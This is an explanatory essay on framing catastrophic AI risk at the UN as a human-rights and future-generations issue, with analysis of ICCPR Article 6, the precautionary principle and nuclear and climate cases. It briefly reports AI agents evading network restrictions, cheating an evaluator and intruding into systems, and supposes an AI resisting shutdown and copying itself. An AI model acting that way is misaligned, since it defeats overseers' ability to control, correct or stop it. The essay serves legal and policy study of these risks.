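# Presenting catastrophic AI risk at the United Nations as a matter of human rights and future generations

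## The choice of language and what each vocabulary can do at the UN

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes death or lasting harm on the scale of whole populations, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. Some campaigners, researchers and officials want the United Nations to act against this danger, and they have to choose how to frame their request. They can use the language of risk and security, as AI researchers mostly do among themselves. They can also restate the claim in terms of human rights (above all the right to life) or of future generations. The UN has different bodies, texts and audiences for each of these vocabularies, so the choice partly determines who hears the demand and what they could do about it.

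An invented case shows the difference. A company's most capable AI system gets out of its test environment, spreads to machines the company does not own, and shuts down the water pumps and the electricity grid of a country of twenty million people. Nobody can direct it, correct it or switch it off. Fears of this kind already have a place at the UN: Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in Geneva in November 2026 that AI might soon be able to cut off the critical infrastructure of entire countries, "either on its own or in the wrong hands", according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*. A campaigner could put the case to a diplomat in any of these forms (the figures are made up):

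- **Risk:** "There is a 2 per cent chance in the next ten years that an AI system escapes control and cuts off water and power to a country of this size. If it happens, 300,000 people will die."
- **Right to life:** "Your government has a duty to protect the lives of the people here, and it fails in that duty if it lets a company build such a system without safeguards."
- **Future generations:** "If we lose control of such systems we may never regain it, and everyone born after us will live with a loss they had no part in choosing."

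### What each sentence asks, and of whom

The risk claim combines a probability and a scale. Multiplying them gives 0.02 × 300,000 = 6,000 expected deaths, which an official can compare with the expected deaths from a pandemic or a dam failure, and with the cost of prevention. The claim involves no culprit or particular victim. It is addressed to anyone who can lower either number, whether a regulator, a company or a group of states, and it lends itself to technical demands. The declaration that the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister announced in September 2026 is a fair example. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that they want international standards, mandatory testing before release, and a legal ban on selling systems that fail.

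The first number is the weak spot. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, Hindustan Times reported. That is one informed person's judgement, and no UN body has issued an estimate that a diplomat could cite instead. Hubinger is also describing an existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The outage in the invented case, which kills 300,000 people, is a catastrophe that humanity would survive.

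The mechanism in all three sentences is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes it as humans being unable to "reliably" direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. "Reliably" lowers the threshold a little, since control that works only some of the time would already count as lost. The UN General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 experts to assess the science of AI outside the military field.

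The right-to-life claim rests on a legal relationship rather than a probability. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 treaty, forbids states to take life arbitrarily and requires them to protect it by law. Lawyers call the second duty a positive obligation because the state must act to meet it, not merely refrain from killing. Where the threat comes from someone else, such as a private company, the usual standard is due diligence, meaning reasonable effort. The claim therefore concerns what the state owes the people under its protection. It reaches the company only through the state, because companies are not parties to the Covenant. The scale of the harm hardly matters, since a single death that a government ought to have prevented can be a violation. The right is also hard to trade away. *Agora* (Sancin, 2024), the introduction to a set of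 law-review articles on AI and the right to life, describes it as the supreme right, which states may not suspend even in war or public emergency.

Campaigners no longer have to supply a percentage, but probability still matters to a lesser degree. A government can protect people only against dangers it could have foreseen, so someone still has to show that an escaped AI system was foreseeable.

The future-generations claim holds only if the damage is irreversible, either because humanity never regains control or because the affected society never recovers. A blackout of a few weeks, however deadly, would make little difference to most people born in 2100. The claim is addressed to the present generation as a whole, acting through governments, on behalf of people who cannot vote, sue or lobby. The main UN text here is the *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), in which governments promise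 to safeguard the "needs and interests" of generations that do not yet exist, a phrase that does not give them rights.

The invented case has some basis in recent events, though nobody's water supply has been cut off. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got round network restrictions, communicated across runs that the company meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. The summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says that no human directed the individual steps. The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it says that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. The Centre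 for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times, but the number of reports rises with public attention as well as with the number of incidents. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls these events a significant loss of control but adds that they have so far happened in cyberspace.

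### What the UN bodies can do

Whether a UN text is legally binding depends first on what kind of text it is. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Examples are the ICCPR and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which Sancin describes as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. A declaration or recommendation records what governments say they intend, and a government that ignores it breaks no law. Examples are the Declaration on Future Generations and the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. Such texts can still lead to treaties. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights bound no state when the General Assembly adopted it in 1948, but eighteen years later states turned much of it into treaties, including the ICCPR.

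Four bodies would be the likeliest to receive a claim in the language of rights or of future generations.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council | 47 states, elected by the General Assembly | Pass resolutions, appoint independent experts and commissions of inquiry, examine each UN member's human rights record in turn |
| Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) | UN staff under the High Commissioner | Investigate, publish reports, advise governments, speak out in public |
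| Human Rights Committee | 18 independent experts | Review reports from states that have ratified the ICCPR, publish "general comments" on what the treaty means, decide complaints from individuals against states that accept the procedure |
| General Assembly | All 193 member states | Adopt declarations, create new bodies, launch treaty negotiations, ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion |

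None of these UN bodies can order a government to pass a law, stop a company from training a model, or send inspectors into a data centre against its owner's wishes. Council and Assembly resolutions are recommendations, although the Assembly can bind members on internal matters such as the budget. The Committee's decisions and general comments carry more legal weight because they interpret a binding treaty, but the Committee cannot enforce them.

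This is harder still because developers of the most advanced systems are concentrated in the United States and China, as Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar told UN News (Kawamori, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*). The United States ratified the ICCPR in 1992 but has never accepted its individual complaints procedure. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it. A resident of the blacked-out country therefore could not bring a complaint to the Human Rights Committee against either of the two governments best placed to have prevented the disaster.

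The Security Council is the UN organ that can bind every member when it decides that something threatens international peace. The language of risk and security suits an appeal to the Council, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggested in September 2026 that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. But the United States and China each hold a veto there, so either can block a decision alone. No member has a veto in the General Assembly, though it cannot compel governments to act. The Assembly created the Scientific Panel, which may inform governments but not tell them what to do, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that first met in Geneva in July 2026.

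### Why campaigners care about wording

UN bodies that cannot compel states to act have to persuade them. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink examined international networks of activists working on human rights, the environment and violence against women. They argue that much of what these networks do is framing, which means describing a situation so that others see it as a wrong, with somebody responsible and something to be done. They found that campaigns were most successful on two kinds of issue. The first was the denial of legal equality of opportunity, and the second was bodily harm to vulnerable people, particularly when a short, clear causal chain linked the harm to a person or institution at fault.

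The invented case only partly meets that test. Patients dying in hospitals without power is clearly bodily harm, but the chain of causes is long. It runs from a training method to a goal that nobody intended, then to an escape, and then to the pumps, and at several links no human makes a decision. The right-to-life sentence shortens the chain by focusing on the government that could have required safeguards and did not. This makes for a better campaign, but it may describe the danger less accurately if that government had no practical means of preventing the escape.

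Richard Price, writing in 1998 about the campaign against landmines, called a related technique "grafting", which means attaching a new claim to a norm that people already accept. The landmine campaigners tied their demand to the old rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and governments that wanted to keep the weapon then had to explain why a rule they said they followed did not apply to it. The technique is attractive for people worried about AI because a government will find it more awkward to dispute that it must protect life than to dispute a forecast about superintelligence.

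Specialists still mostly treat catastrophic AI risk and human rights separately. Sancin observed in 2024 that writing on AI and human rights usually deals with privacy, free expression, equality, detention and access to justice, and that in-depth research on AI and the right to life did not yet exist. She introduces six articles, on subjects from autonomous weapons to space objects and supply chains, and by her summary none discusses a system that escapes its makers' control. The division remained in July 2026, when the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) placed loss of control in its findings on security. Its separate findings on human rights open with a list of rights at stake that includes expression, privacy, non-discrimination, access to justice, health and development, but not life.

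Charli Carpenter argued in *"Lost" Causes* (2014) that whether a grave problem becomes an international campaign depends largely on a small number of large, well-connected organisations, whose endorsement persuades others that the issue is serious. These organisations considered an issue's severity, but also who was raising it, whether it fitted their own and their partners' existing work, and whether it encroached on another group's area of work. A cause that began among AI researchers and company employees probably starts at some distance from these organisations. Familiar vocabulary is one way to reduce that distance, though Carpenter's findings suggest that who raises the issue may matter as much as what they say.

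People at the UN already disagree about how to talk about AI risk. On 7 September 2026 Türk told the Human Rights Council that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity" (New Vision, *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief*, 2026). Two weeks later several members of the Scientific Panel objected to apocalyptic talk from people in the industry (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*). Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the Panel, said that investing in fear was not much help. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs it, complained that the debate treats the danger as either the end of everything or nothing much. Yet in July, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) launched its preliminary report, Ressa had spoken of risks "to our species". The other co-chair, the computer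 scientist Yoshua Bengio, called in September for a rational discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity. They disagreed about how to talk about the danger, but none of them denied it.

Some who want the UN to act would base the case on the right to life, because most states have already bound themselves to protect it. Others prefer the language of future generations because it can express permanent loss. A third group would keep to the language of risk and security, including probabilities, because they suspect that restating the danger in other terms leaves out the features that distinguish it. Türk used all three vocabularies in September 2026. The disagreement depends on questions that evidence can at least partly settle: whether human rights law applies to a disaster that has not happened, what a claim loses when it is restated in another vocabulary, which governments and organisations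 would start or stop supporting it as a result, and how earlier campaigns fared when they changed their language.

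## The case for right-to-life language

Most of what campaigners ask of the UN on AI would require governments to agree to something new, such as a treaty, an inspectorate or red lines (agreed prohibitions on certain AI behaviours, capabilities or uses). Campaigners who invoke the right to life can instead ask whether a government is meeting an obligation it has already accepted. More than 170 states have ratified the ICCPR, which protects that right, as do the regional human rights treaties of Europe, the Americas and Africa.

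States clearly owe this duty, and the Human Rights Committee already has the job of questioning them about it. When the Committee reviews a state's report, campaign groups can submit their own accounts and suggest questions. Even without a treaty on advanced AI, a Committee member could use the next review to ask a government's delegation what law prevents a company from releasing a system it cannot shut down.

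The fullest legal version of this position is *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), by three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. It argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. The professors turn to human rights law partly because human rights bodies and courts already monitor states and hear complaints, whereas in other areas of international law it may be hard to find a tribunal with jurisdiction over a dispute about AI. They call this a "viable campaigning and litigation option" and point to climate campaigners who took precautionary arguments to human rights tribunals. The claim is easier to defend for campaigning than for litigation, which depends on rules about who may complain and about what.

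They also argue that the right to life is part of customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. This would matter most for China, which has not ratified the Covenant. But the argument about AI depends on the duty to protect life, which is probably less secure in customary law than the ban on arbitrary killing.

### A four-step argument

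In outline, the professors reason as follows:

1. There is a chance that AI will cause human extinction. Nobody can rule it out, and nobody could reverse it.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the possible harm is this grave.
3. The right to life includes a positive obligation to protect people against grave threats, and precaution helps to determine how much protection a state owes.
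4. States must therefore regulate AI development, including development by private companies, and must cooperate with each other in doing so.

Druzin and colleagues begin by distinguishing risks that scientists agree exist, risks whose likelihood is unclear, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They put extinction by AI among the disputed risks and do not claim that catastrophe is likely. Their evidence includes a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also explain why a very capable system might be hard to stop. It could not achieve its goal if someone switched it off, so it might resist, and it might copy itself across the internet so that no single switch could stop it.

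Their abstract describes the risk as "non-zero". That is too low a bar for a legal duty, since almost any activity has some chance of ending in disaster. The courts they cite ask for more. In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea looked for "plausible indications of potential risks". In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents got round network restrictions and broke into another company's systems. Those events are plausible indications of loss of control, but much weaker evidence of extinction. However, a right-to-life claim does not need extinction. The 300,000 deaths in the invented blackout would be more than enough, so a campaigner could use the professors' argument without its most contested premise.

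### How firm the precautionary principle is

Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Its best-known wording is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN environment conference in 1992. Druzin and colleagues trace the principle's spread from treaties on the ozone layer, the climate and the sea to agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Because the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns, they infer that the principle protects people from dangerous technologies in general, and so from AI.

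The professors' footnotes show that lawyers still dispute much of this. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that the precautionary principle still awaited an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued the following year that in general international law it covers only the environment. The 2011 seabed opinion was more favourable, but described only "a trend" towards customary status. Ambrus (2012), in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, still found the principle's meaning and application uncertain even within environmental law. In support of a wider reading, the professors cite a leading textbook which holds that the principle now has a role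 beyond the environment. Their second step is therefore defensible but disputed. Applying the principle to AI goes further still, and they cite no court that has done so.

Lawyers who accept the principle also disagree about whether it requires states to act or only allows them to. The professors' best evidence for a requirement is again the 2011 opinion, which tied precaution to due diligence. On this view, a state that ignores plausible signs of danger fails to make the reasonable effort it owes. This version suits a right-to-life claim well, because precaution then needs no legal standing of its own. It only describes how careful a state must be in carrying out a duty it has for other reasons.

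Even if the principle only permits governments to act, it would help those that want to. Suppose a country banned the sale of AI systems that failed safety tests, as the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister have proposed, and an exporting country brought a trade complaint. The first country could defend its ban without conclusive proof of the danger. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority of qualified scientists.

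The most ambitious reading would reverse the burden of proof, so that developers had to show that their systems were safe, rather than the state having to show that they were dangerous. Druzin and colleagues find some support for this. Under the General Assembly's 1982 World Charter for Nature, activities should not proceed when their potential harms are not fully understood. Judge Christopher Weeramantry, dissenting in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests, reasoned that the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it. His reasoning fits AI companies well, since outsiders depend on them for much of what they know about the companies' most capable systems. But Druzin and colleagues concede that this reading "has not yet received sufficient international support".

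Argentina made a version of this argument in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), an International Court of Justice case about industrial plants on a river that the two countries share. It argued that the precautionary approach in their 1975 river treaty shifted the burden of proof, and Uruguay replied that no explicit wording in the treaty did so. The Court accepted that precaution might help in interpreting the treaty, but declined to reverse the burden. The *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, who was in the majority, criticised his colleagues for neglecting general principles of law, including precaution. The professors cite a later commentary by the same judge for the view that the principle may oblige states to act. The strongest readings of precaution come largely from judges writing outside the Court's main opinions.

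*Pulp Mills* weakens the case for AI regulation less than it might seem to, because the Court was deciding which of two governments had to prove its allegations in a lawsuit. The ruling does not stop a parliament from passing a licensing law that makes AI developers prove their systems safe, as many countries already require of drug makers. The Court also found that Uruguay had broken a duty to negotiate before it approved preliminary work. This suggests duties to notify and consult other states may be easier to enforce than a general duty of caution.

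The professors overreach when they say that no AI product should go on the market until people fully understand its potential harms. They argue elsewhere that much of the danger comes from our inability to predict what such systems will do, so their standard, taken literally, would keep every advanced system off the market indefinitely. It is hard to find support for that in a principle that calls for "cost-effective measures".

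### The benefits that caution would delay

Opponents of such regulation object that it would sacrifice definite benefits to avoid speculative harms. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks and would wait until regulators know more. McGinnis draws on Cass Sunstein, the American legal scholar who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle paralyses decision-makers, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, and a rule against taking risks therefore forbids them all. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, writing in 2019 for an American technology think tank, warned that applying the precautionary principle to AI would slow growth and social progress because of exaggerated fears.

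The professors reply that cost-effectiveness differs from cost-benefit analysis. A government that must be cost-effective chooses the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, but it need not show that this level is worth the price. They also reply that Sunstein himself makes an exception for catastrophe. He accepts precaution against "a potentially catastrophic risk to which probabilities cannot be assigned", and proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle under which regulators may keep a large margin of safety with less evidence than usual.

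This is a good answer to critics who rely on Sunstein, but it is not enough to establish a legal duty. Sunstein was writing about sensible policy, and his agreement that regulation is reasonable does not make it compulsory under international law. His exception also applies only where nobody can assign a probability, and some AI researchers do offer percentages. If a government took those seriously, it would again have to weigh costs and benefits, although a probability anywhere near 10 per cent would be enough to justify regulation.

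The critics could also put their objection in right-to-life terms. The Human Rights Committee counts tuberculosis and malaria among the conditions states should protect people from, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics encourages governments to use AI to improve health and protect life. If regulation delayed a treatment that AI would have helped discover, people would die because of the delay. The best response is probably to limit the rules to the systems most likely to escape control and leave medical tools alone. That would reduce the conflict, though some of the most useful research may come from the general-purpose systems that worry people most.

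### What the Human Rights Committee has already said

The argument does not depend entirely on precaution, because the Covenant has its own threshold. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 *General comment No. 36* on Article 6, states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations that can result in loss of life", and they may violate the article even if nobody dies. IALANA (2019), an association of lawyers who campaign against nuclear arms, notes that lawyers generally regard such comments as authentic interpretations of the treaty. IALANA has an interest in saying so, but the view is common.

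A state's duty to protect life covers threats from "private persons and entities", and the UN Human Rights Committee lists transport companies, private hospitals and security firms among the businesses that states must supervise. AI developers could reasonably be added to that list. The measures a state takes must be reasonable and must not "impose disproportionate burdens" on it, so a government would not have to prevent every death it possibly could. But a government could also use this limit to argue that stopping its leading companies from training new models would be a disproportionate burden.

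Druzin and colleagues argue that a threat to life need not come from a human being, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to natural disasters. On that reasoning, the duty could cover an escaped system that is no longer carrying out anyone's wishes. The UN Human Rights Committee takes a similarly broad view and wants states to have contingency plans for hurricanes, radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". The last of these is very close to the invented blackout. But this duty falls on the government whose people lose their water and power. It would have to arrange back-up pumps and emergency services, which would save lives but would not control the developer.

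A campaigner who wants a state to control the developer needs the Committee's passage on companies that affect people in other countries. Under that passage, states must ensure that corporate activities on their territory respect the right to life where they have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on people elsewhere. So if the company in the invented case is American, the United States has a duty under the Committee's reading towards people in the blacked-out country.

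Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) describes this test as arguably wider than usual. The usual test is whether a state has power or effective control over a person, while the Committee's is whether the state has such power or control over that person's enjoyment of the right to life. The word "direct" could also cause trouble, because a government's lawyers would say that the long chain of causes in the invented case made the impact indirect.

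The Committee told states to "pay due regard to the precautionary approach" only in a paragraph about the environment and climate change. Druzin and colleagues would extend this to every large and uncertain threat, arguing that courts should interpret rights in a way that makes them effective in practice. They quote Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, who told his fellow members that states cannot wait until the last minute and must deal with the causes of a violation. This reading is sensible and the Committee could adopt it, but it is not in the comment, and "due regard" is mild wording even for climate change.

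The UN Human Rights Committee came closest to reversing the burden of proof in its comments on autonomous weapons, which act without human judgment. It said that nobody should develop and operate them "unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6". According to the Committee's 2018 drafting record, a member named Politi worried that a proposed phrase would let AI-controlled weapons escape a disclosure rule. Campaigners have since built on this kind of reasoning. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* argues that such weapons could not interpret complex situations well enough to use force lawfully.

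The parallel with loss of control is imperfect. According to Sancin's summary, Shany's article on these weapons covers whether they can apply the laws of war, whether they lower the protection people receive in practice, and whether machines should make life-and-death decisions. All three issues concern machines deliberately sent to fight, whereas the water-pump disaster begins with a commercial system that nobody built as a weapon.

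The UN Human Rights Committee's general comment on the right to life says that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction, especially nuclear weapons, is incompatible with respect for that right. It refers to their power to destroy life "on a catastrophic scale", which shows that the right can cover dangers to whole populations. It also says that states must take all necessary measures to keep such weapons from non-state groups. This duty would apply fairly directly if an AI system could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. The comment therefore gives campaigners stronger support for arguments about the misuse of AI than for arguments about loss of control.

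Several nuclear-armed states argued during the drafting that weapons of mass destruction fell outside the Covenant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD*. The Committee rejected their view, but none of them has since disarmed. A general comment can settle the independent experts' view of the law without changing how the governments that matter most behave. Campaigners should expect a similar result if the Committee ever extends the comment to advanced AI.

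### What a government would have to do

If the duty exists, it is fairly conventional. Druzin and colleagues derive it from European Court of Human Rights decisions about dangerous activities. States must have laws covering the licensing, operation, security and supervision of the activity, and those laws must require the people who run it to protect the public. If people die, the state must investigate and punish those at fault. They add that a developer who goes ahead knowing that the effects are unpredictable should bear more responsibility, because that ignorance is a choice.

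The argument for a duty to cooperate relies on a 2001 dispute in which Ireland feared radioactive pollution from a British nuclear fuel plant. The Law of the Sea Tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks and devise ways of dealing with them. The order is useful support for sharing incident reports and test results, but it concerned only two neighbours and a single plant, and it falls far short of a duty to agree on limits to AI development.

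The professors deliberately leave open what form AI regulation should take, and the European Court allows governments considerable discretion over the means. A diplomat convinced by this argument would know that her government had to act, but she would still need to draw on the technical debate to decide which systems to license and what tests to require.

The United States is the obvious first target, and people worried about AI have argued since 2023 that its inaction may already breach Article 6. Leading American companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In 2023 the White House's AI research plan listed "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" among long-term risks. The argument is that the government therefore cannot claim the danger was unforeseeable, and that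 licensing and supervision are well within its power. The United States does not accept complaints from individuals, but it has accepted the Committee's authority to consider complaints from other states.

One sentence in a research plan is weak evidence that deaths were foreseeable, and a later administration could disown it. The July 2026 report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now makes foreseeability easier to argue. The United States also disputes the law, which is a harder problem. While the Committee was drafting its comment, the US government objected to the Committee's views on people abroad and on private companies. Those objections do not release the United States from the treaty, but they mean American officials would contest the argument's first premises.

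A newer paper, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), asserts much more confidently that international law and the laws of most states give people a right to be protected by their governments from catastrophic harms caused by AI. It cites Articles 6 and 9 of the Covenant, the Genocide Convention and the 1998 European judgment *Osman v. United Kingdom*. The point gets only a few paragraphs, because it is a premise for a different argument, and the support is uneven. Genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, so an accidental loss of control would not qualify. *Osman* concerns a "real and immediate risk" to particular people, which is a harder test to meet than the foreseeability standard in General comment No. 36.

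Alexander and Simon's main question is also awkward for campaigners: what would happen if the law one day recognised some AI systems as persons with a right to continued existence? They conclude that the human right to safety would still justify an off-switch that suspends a system and preserves it, but that permanent deletion would be harder to defend. Yoshua Bengio, the Scientific Panel's co-chair, is among those who oppose rights for AI because such rights could make a dangerous system harder to shut down.

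## Whether a human rights body would hear the claim

Druzin and colleagues would take the right-to-life argument to tribunals as well as to diplomats. Individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee under the ICCPR only if the state concerned has joined a separate treaty, the Optional Protocol. The Committee first decides whether a complaint is admissible, meaning whether it may consider the substance. It has ruled several complaints about large and uncertain dangers inadmissible.

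A complaint about advanced AI would have to meet five requirements:

1. Jurisdiction: the state must have duties under the treaty towards the person who complains.
2. Victim status: what the state did or failed to do must affect the complainant personally. Nobody may sue on behalf of the public at large, which lawyers call an *actio popularis*.
3. Imminence or foreseeability: if the harm has not happened yet, it must be close enough, or likely enough, to count.
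4. Causation: the complainant must connect the harm to the state's conduct.
5. Exhaustion of domestic remedies: the complainant must try the national courts first, unless they offer no reasonable prospect of success.

In practice, victim status and imminence are hard to separate, because someone who has not yet suffered harm can be a victim only if the harm is imminent.

### Nuclear complaints

The nearest precedents involve nuclear waste and nuclear weapons, where people also feared deaths that might never come. In 1980 the head of a residents' group in Port Hope, a Canadian town of 10,000 people, complained about some 200,000 tons of radioactive waste stored near homes and a public swimming pool. According to Robb, in *International Environmental Law Reports*, she acted for herself, for 129 residents who had authorised her, and for future generations. The Committee said in *E.H.P. v. Canada*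 (1982) that the complaint raised serious issues about the duty to protect life. It accepted that she could represent herself and the residents, and left open whether anyone could represent future generations. But it rejected the complaint because she had not first gone to the Canadian courts. She had argued that lawsuits would be useless because radiation injuries take so long to appear, but the Committee listed several she could bring.

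A decade later, 6,588 Dutch citizens objected to their government's agreement to host 48 cruise missiles with nuclear warheads, which they said would make the base a target. The missiles never arrived, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed an arms control treaty in 1987. In *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee applied the test that later complainants have had to meet. Any number of people could complain together, but to qualify as victims they had to show an existing or imminent violation of the right to life that was "specific to each of them", and none could. The Committee added that the complaints procedure was not designed for public debate about policy matters such as disarmament.

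The case closest to AI is the UN Human Rights Committee's *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996). In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would carry out underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Bordes and Temeharo, who lived in Tahiti, complained that radiation would reach them through the air and through fish, and that the tests would crack the atolls and make a catastrophic accident more likely. They wanted the Committee to ask France to hold off until an independent commission had found the tests safe. The Committee twice declined, and France carried out six tests. The Committee then ruled the complaint inadmissible. It described the claim about an accident as "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and said it could not determine whether the claim was correct.

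The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the European Court, had already rejected a nearly identical complaint. It held that "mere suspicion or conjecture" was not enough, according to European Sources Online.

A government defending itself over AI would probably quote the passage about scientific controversy first, and it could easily find respected researchers who think extinction by AI is far-fetched. The complainant could answer with the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which would help show that loss of control is a real danger but not how near it is.

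More than 2,000 Dutch citizens tried again before the UN Human Rights Committee a decade after the French tests. They objected to their government's view that using nuclear weapons could be lawful. They also argued that imminence should be judged differently when the threat is nuclear destruction, and urged the Committee to reconsider its approach. In *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), the Committee applied the 1993 test without discussing the argument about imminence.

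In 1984 the UN Human Rights Committee issued a general comment that ranked nuclear weapons "among the greatest threats to the right to life which confront mankind today". Both Dutch groups and the Tahitians relied on it, and the Committee repeated the sentence when it dismissed the complaint against France. So a strong official statement about AI, from the High Commissioner or the Committee itself, would not make a worried citizen qualify as a victim.

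### Climate and pollution

The Committee has been more willing to hear complaints about climate change. Ioane Teitiota, from the Pacific island state of Kiribati, asked New Zealand for protection because the rising sea was contaminating fresh water and people were fighting over the land that remained. New Zealand refused and deported him in 2015. The UN Human Rights Committee (2020) agreed to hear his complaint, reasoning that in deportation cases the requirement of imminence applies mainly to the removal. But it found no violation. It accepted that Kiribati would probably become uninhabitable, but reasoned that the 10 to 15 years Teitiota predicted left time for Kiribati and other countries to protect its people or move them.

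Two members dissented. Vasilka Sancin, who later wrote the introduction to the law-review articles on AI and the right to life, thought New Zealand should have had to prove that the family would have safe drinking water. Duncan Laki Muhumuza thought New Zealand had placed an unreasonable burden of proof on Teitiota. Their approach would help someone bringing a complaint about AI, who has little access to what a company knows about its own systems.

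The majority said that life in a country at risk of disappearing under the sea could become incompatible with the right to life with dignity before the country was submerged. That reasoning helps people whose surroundings get worse year by year. It may not help much with claims about AI, because a system that escapes control might cause no visible harm until it causes a great deal of harm.

Eight residents of four low-lying Australian islands in the Torres Strait got further in *Billy v. Australia*, which the Committee decided in July 2022. They complained, for themselves and six of their children, that Australia had failed to cut its emissions or protect their homes. The village on one island flooded every year, and a tidal surge on another had destroyed family graves and scattered the remains. Australia replied that many states had caused climate change, that nobody could trace the islanders'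 losses to Australian policy, and that the harm they feared had not yet happened.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2023) rejects those arguments as reasons not to hear the case. The Committee found that the country's failures to act came within Australia's jurisdiction because it was wealthy and a large emitter. The islanders were extremely vulnerable and could not afford to protect themselves. The flooding and erosion had already begun, so the risk to their rights was "more than a theoretical possibility".

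They won part of their complaint. According to *C.C.P.R., 21 July 2022, Daniel Billy and Others v Australia*, a commentary on the decision, the Committee found that Australia had been too slow to protect the islands and had thereby violated the islanders' rights to their home, their private and family life and their minority culture. The finding rested on this delay rather than on Australia's greenhouse gas emissions. The Committee did not find a violation of the right to life, because Australia still had time to act, if necessary by relocating the islanders. Five of the eighteen members who took part disagreed and would have found that this right was violated too. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Daniel Billy and others v Australia (Torres Strait Islanders Petition)*, the Committee asked Australia to compensate the islanders, consult them and continue taking measures to keep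 their communities safe. *‘Promising More than It Delivers’?* (2023), a law journal article, describes the decision as the Committee's first to link human rights violations to a state's failure to adapt to climate change.

Another UN body, the Committee on the Rights of the Child, considered harm across borders in *Sacchi v. Argentina and others* (2021). Sixteen children, including Greta Thunberg, complained about the emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The Committee accepted that a state can owe duties to children abroad if it controls the source of the emissions and could have foreseen the harm. It also accepted that a state remains responsible for its own share when other states contribute. But it rejected the complaint because the children had not first tried the courts of the five countries.

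The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter about claims that cross borders. In April 2024 it dismissed a case that six young Portuguese people had brought against Portugal and 32 other states. The Court held that a state does not have jurisdiction over people abroad merely because its emissions affect them.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz*, a case brought by an association of more than 2,000 older women who said that heatwaves endangered them. The Court found that Switzerland's weak climate policy violated the right to private and family life, and did not rule separately on the right to life. It let the association sue but rejected the individual complaints of four women, because none had shown both intense enough exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for protection. The Court applied a lenient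 test for causation. The association had to prove only that reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that the harm would have been avoided but for Switzerland's failings.

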